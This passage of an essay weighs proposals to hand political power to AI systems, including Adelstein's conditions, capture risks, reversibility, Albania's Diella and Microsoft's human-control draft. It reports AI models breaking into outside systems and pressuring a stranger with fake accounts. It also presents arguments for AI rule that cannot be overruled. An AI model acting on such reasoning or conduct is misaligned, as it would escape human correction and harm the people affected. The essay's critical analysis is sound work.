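He also wants the AIs to reflect on ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. Fixing today's values forever would be like letting the ancient Egyptians choose ours. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly argues in an interview with Wiblin that locking in our best guesses about a good future would also lock in errors we can't yet see.

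Adelstein compares three futures. In the best, AIs find the correct moral theory and use the universe's resources accordingly. If there are no moral truths to find, AIs could instead work out a compromise between the theories that thoughtful people would hold. In the third future, which he expects if humans keep control, nobody directs resources by any moral theory. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10% of the best future, and the undirected future less than 10% of the compromise. On these guesses, a future run by humans would be worth less than 1% of the best one.

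He thinks the gaps are so large because small differences in moral theory have enormous consequences. Some philosophers hold that a population is better the more total welfare it contains, so a vast number of barely happy lives could be ideal. Others hold that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level, and by their standard the same population might be worse than no population at all.

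This is a reason to get ethics right, but it also makes handing power to an AI riskier. If a slightly wrong moral theory loses nearly all the possible value, an AI that is much wiser than people but still slightly wrong might lose it too. Adelstein accepts that an improved version of present models would probably lose most of that value, though he expects even that AI to do better than human rule.

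### His conditions, and present systems

He wants AIs to meet six conditions before they take over most critical decisions:

1. There is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, either from their behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave or from research into their internal workings.
2. They are good at philosophy, and want to find moral truths even when people disagree with them.
3. They don't lock in whatever they happen to value now.
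4. Their preferences are stable, and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly more intelligent than people before they receive most of them.
6. They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and have then spent some time advising humans on important decisions.

Present systems are a long way from this. Adelstein says they lack stable preferences, and in a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog rates their philosophy below that of doctoral students but above that of most undergraduates. Their developers have also reported problems with the first condition. In assessments published in September and October 2026, Anthropic describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests, and one that used fake accounts to pressure a stranger. It judged the break-ins reckless and the fake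 accounts seriously dishonest. A ruler that behaved like this even occasionally would not be the perfectly just ruler in the thought experiment.

### Marking an exam without the answers

The conditions are useful only to the extent that we can test for them. One reader who commented on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, had an AI write a critique. Its main objection, which is a good one, is that philosophers disagree about which populations are best, so nobody can write a test on the subject and know which answers are right.

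Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He describes two ways to check whether their answers are right.

The first relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers grade a generation of AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with its conclusions. The AIs that do best then grade the next generation, and so on. Each generation could pass on its mistakes. If each kept 95% of the previous one's ability to tell good reasoning from bad, about 60% would be left after ten generations. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for the Forethought podcast, doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough.

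The second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligences that reason differently, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the best performers about ethics. This should weed out careless reasoners. But two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether adding a barely happy life improves the world, and no forecast could show which was right. Adelstein admits that success in ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

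He would also look for agreement between AIs built in different ways. Agreement is good evidence only if the AIs' errors are independent, but models trained on much the same human writing probably share some errors.

The graders would also struggle because Adelstein expects the right answers to look bizarre. If they mark down strange conclusions, they will train AIs to repeat human opinions, and hand-off will gain little. If they don't, they may be unable to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction. Checking whether the AI still shared human values wouldn't settle the question, because Adelstein wants AIs to follow the moral truth, if there is one, wherever it differs from those values.

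These problems are less serious for a town budget, because residents can wait to see whether a bridge holds and compare the AI's cost estimates with the bills. The AI's answers are hardest to check on the questions that make Adelstein want to hand decisions over to it.

### Who holds the keys

An AI that passed every test might later change. Another reader at Forethought objects that states and companies can rewrite an AI's whole mind, which nobody can yet do to a human official. If one AI ran every institution, anyone who took control of it would control them all.

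Adelstein replies that an AI controlled by a company or state would presumably not be virtuous, and so would not qualify. The reader answers that its owners could make it virtuous to win people's trust, then seize control after the hand-off. The reader is right, because even if an AI is virtuous when tested, someone with access to it could change it later.

Adelstein gives two better answers in the essay. One is to restrict who may build such AIs, as governments restrict nuclear weapons, perhaps by having an international project build them. The other is to require the leading AIs of several companies to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, while outside investigators check for collusion. Both make capture harder, but only a few companies build leading AIs, so a conspiracy might not need many members.

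The reader's claim that the chance of capture approaches 100% over time is true if the yearly risk never falls. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of capture within sixty years is about 45%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance would stay below 2% however long the AI ruled. A safe hand-off therefore needs security that keeps improving.

### Taking power back

Making the AI impossible to alter would help protect it against capture, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting or removing it, and the town would have to live with whatever it became. If the residents keep an off switch, they have to stop anyone else from using it.

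Adelstein would like an early hand-off to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. According to the AI-written critique, this reversibility is an illusion, because no law could force AIs to give up power if they were far more intelligent than people and ran the infrastructure. Sparrow's point about a friendly superintelligence applies here, since people could take power back only if the AI let them.

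Adelstein also argues that leaving power with humans may be irreversible, because humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't think it's obvious that human rule with the option of handing over power later is less risky than AI rule with the option of taking it back. But an AI ruler's mistakes could last much longer than a human ruler's, because an AI might never die or need anyone's help. Human rulers die, depend on other people's cooperation and have often lost power.

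Reversibility also fits badly with his case against a hybrid system, in which humans consult AI but keep the final say. He compares a human veto to letting a chess beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. He expects people to strongly dislike and ignore the AIs' most valuable recommendations, for example about the suffering of wild animals. But people who would veto such a recommendation would also vote to take power back from an AI that acted on it. To get the benefits he hopes for, they would have to commit in advance not to take power back. He and Moorhouse discussed whether people should do that.

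The chess comparison assumes that everyone knows which player is stronger and that both want to win. If Carlsen might have taken a bribe to lose, even a beginner's veto over his moves could be useful.

### Digital minds and distant galaxies

One of Adelstein's replies to the worry that hand-off would take away people's say is that refusing to hand off might exclude far more beings. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and cites an estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that there could be a quadrillion times as many of them as humans. If they can suffer and have interests, humans who kept all political power would rule a huge population that had no vote. Giving digital minds political rights would end that and also bring about a hand-off, because they would soon outnumber human voters.

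It is uncertain whether digital minds will have interests. If they do, that is a strong reason to protect them and perhaps to give them votes, but it supports a different kind of government from the one Adelstein recommends. Giving votes to a million digital minds would make the self-governing public larger, and the new voters might be no wiser than the town's 10,000 adults. If only those that passed his tests could vote, they would be rulers chosen for their wisdom, and the rest would still have no vote.

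Elections would also be easy to buy if digital minds could vote. If each one cost £1 to run, anyone with £10,001 could create enough loyal voters to outvote a town of 10,000 voters.

One reader doubts that humans would notice much difference between an enlightened AI despot and a republic in which 99% of the voters were digital. One reply, also at Forethought, is that a single vote already counts for almost nothing in any large democracy, so democracy is valuable there mainly because it governs better. That reply will not satisfy people who think voters can jointly author a law without individually controlling it. But humans might still jointly author the laws of such a republic if they and the digital voters shared enough aims.

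His other main proposal is to divide territory. Humans would keep the solar system and a good share of resources, and AIs would decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Few people have plans for distant galaxies, so most would get nearly everything they wanted. He accepts that humans would go on making moral mistakes in their own territory, but thinks the deal would be worth it.

This is his most attractive idea for anyone who cares about the town, because the residents could keep their bridge, their pool and their December vote. It would also leave each person's career alone. But humans would hold one small region while AIs controlled everything around it, so the humans would keep it only as long as the AIs honoured the deal. A perfect ruler would honour it, and that could satisfy people who judge arrangements by their results, but not republicans.

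### Would a wise AI hand power back?

Adelstein also argues that if it is wrong to take decisions away from people, AIs that reason better than people about ethics would probably know it and could let people run their own affairs. Hand-off therefore seems to have no downside, because the AIs will restore self-government if it matters, and people will get better decisions if it doesn't.

The argument works well against someone who thinks self-government is one good among others, because a wise AI would give it the right weight and might well decide that the town should write its own budget. But if the AI wrongly concluded that self-government was worthless and ended it, people would lose their best means of correcting the mistake.

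The argument works less well against someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves. If consent matters, a surgeon needs it before operating and can't skip it on the grounds that a wise surgeon would know whether it mattered. Similarly, a right to self-government would include the right to decide whether to hand over power, so an AI that took power without people's agreement couldn't justify doing so by discovering that right later.

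The AI could return decisions to the residents without giving up its power over them. Unless it also made itself removable, they would still need its permission to write their budget.

### When the stakes are astronomical

Adelstein thinks that even if self-government has value of its own, the stakes would far outweigh it, because handing power to AI might benefit billions of digital beings for every human who lost a say. He adds that it would be right to take away one person's vote if that prevented a war that would wipe out a continent.

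The loss from a ruler that fails beyond repair grows with the stakes, even as a fixed value for authorship shrinks to almost nothing in the threshold formula. Suppose the future is worth 100 under a good AI, 1 under humans, as Adelstein's guesses suggest, and 0 under an AI that has failed beyond repair. Handing power now to an AI with a 20% chance of such a failure would be worth 80. If fifty years of testing would cut that chance to 5%, and the delay reduced the future's value by 1%, waiting would be worth about 94.

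Waiting is also risky, since people might use the time to rule out hand-off permanently. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless the chance of that is more than about 15%. If a failed AI could fill the universe with suffering, making its future worth −100, that threshold would rise to about a third. Large stakes are therefore a reason for patience as well as for hand-off. Adelstein agrees that people should wait for aligned AI, but worries that efforts to prevent hand-off in the short term will make it less likely ever to happen.

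Even if self-government doubled the value of human rule from 1 to 2, the results of this calculation would barely change. But the same numbers would justify some terrible choices. A human dictator with a 2% chance of bringing about the best future and a 98% chance of bringing about a worthless one would be worth 2, which makes him a better bet than a democracy worth 1. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the numbers, or to think that people's right to govern themselves doesn't belong in such a calculation.

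### Guardians that hold back

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold find a similar conflict when they start from concerns about safety. They argue that powerful machines need to be morally better than humans, because people are tribal and often ignore the suffering of strangers. This creates two problems. The first is that people have to tell the machines what to aim for, though they disagree about it themselves. The second is that if they succeed, they may lose their autonomy to machines that won't let them behave badly. Price and Vold accept that losing such freedom can be progress, as when countries banned slavery and child labour. But they ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well placed that nobody notices them.

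They conclude that people who give machines general intelligence will have to give them moral authority too. That doesn't always follow. An accountant who refuses to falsify Marta's books behaves well but has no authority over her. The conclusion is more plausible if machines do nearly all the work. If every bank, builder and delivery van belonged to a system that refused to take part in something, the residents couldn't do it, and the refusals would work like a law that nobody had passed.

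Some writers on superintelligence have therefore imagined one that deliberately limits its help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. One of his aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he suggested that a superintelligence could improve the background rules of people's world and let them shape their own lives within those rules, instead of arranging every outcome. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that people might resent losing their autonomy even to a perfectly benevolent AI, and might prefer one that steps in only when something goes catastrophically wrong.

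A guardian bound by fixed rules can leave people serious decisions to make. Suppose it has promised to prevent deaths from collapsing structures and do nothing else. The residents choose to build a pool instead of repairing their bridge, and the guardian closes the bridge the night before it would have fallen. Nobody dies, but the town spends a winter without a bridge and has to find the money for a new one. The residents can learn from the results of their decision, though they may inspect bridges less carefully in future.

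The guardian's power depends on who decides what counts as a catastrophe. If the guardian decides, it may count a bad budget or a bad choice of career, and only its own restraint limits its power. This is Mill's dilemma about a despot who refrains from using his power. If the residents define a catastrophe and can change the definition, the guardian is their agent, but they might leave out a danger that only the guardian can see.

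### Who can overrule whom

Between human rule without AI and a complete hand-off there are several other arrangements, and they differ mainly in who has the last word.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to an elected council | Recommends a budget | The council, every time |
| Personal voting agents | Vote on each proposal for their owners | Each owner, but only for one vote |
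| Official with narrow powers | Decides one kind of case, such as tenders | A minister, a court or an auditor |
| Guardian against catastrophe | Blocks a few disastrous decisions | Nobody at the time, or it could not do its job |
| Full hand-off | Makes most important decisions | Nobody, unless the AI allows it |

An AI adviser doesn't change people's standing, but they may ignore good advice or follow all of it without reading it. The AI could also help people understand one another instead of recommending a decision. In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) argues for AI as a mediator rather than a sovereign, because people with different outlooks notice different errors, and a single way of reasoning would miss some of them. This gives residents a reason to keep taking part in decisions whenever an adviser might be wrong.

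*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent, trained on their views, that would read each bill and vote on it. This would give people a say on far more questions than they have time to study. They could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in whenever they liked. Marta could let her agent vote on drainage and vote on the pool herself.

Lavi worries that people might be careless with opinions they don't have to put into practice, that the agents could be fed false information, and that votes might not stay secret. Lavi thinks the most pressing problem is that powerful people would have to set the system up and then give up their power. The companies that made the agents might also gain power. If the town voted 5,100 to 4,900 for the bridge, a company could reverse the result by altering 101 agents, and owners who never checked their votes would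 not find out.

Albania seems to have gone furthest towards an AI official. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would make public tenders completely incorruptible. But there is no public evidence that Diella has the power to decide anything. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for the virtual minister. The Albanian Government's own list of ministers also gives him that responsibility. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026.

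Although Diella has the title of minister, even its planned role is that of a servant, in the terms used for the town's perfect decider. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes a system that would help to draft contract terms, set eligibility rules and price limits, and check documents, with human experts approving each stage. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that in November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement model in which AI would analyse risks and prepare paperwork, while Diella kept a file on each business. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand.

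Albania also shows why capture is a practical worry. An AI that takes no bribes offers little protection if people who take them can change how it scores bids. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the tenders in question, and the investigation was still under way in August 2026.

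### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's position is almost the opposite of Adelstein's. In September 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

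Adelstein wants developers to build AIs that care about the moral truth and may come to disagree with people about it. He praises the document that sets out Claude's values, in which Anthropic says it hopes Claude will follow a true universal ethics if one exists. Under Microsoft's draft, a model that discovered such an ethics could tell people about it but could not act against their instructions.

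Microsoft's rule lets people stop an AI that is mistaken, or that someone has tampered with, before the damage becomes permanent. The rule would do harm if the AI were perfect, because people would be making a mistake each time they overruled the AI. But present systems might be mistaken or tampered with, so the rule suits them much better than handing them control would.

But human control can mean control by very few people. An AI that always accepts orders from an authorised person would obey a corrupt official as readily as an elected council, and would be more useful to a tyrant than an AI with a conscience. To govern themselves with such an AI, the town's residents would need to control who may give it orders and be able to revoke that authority.
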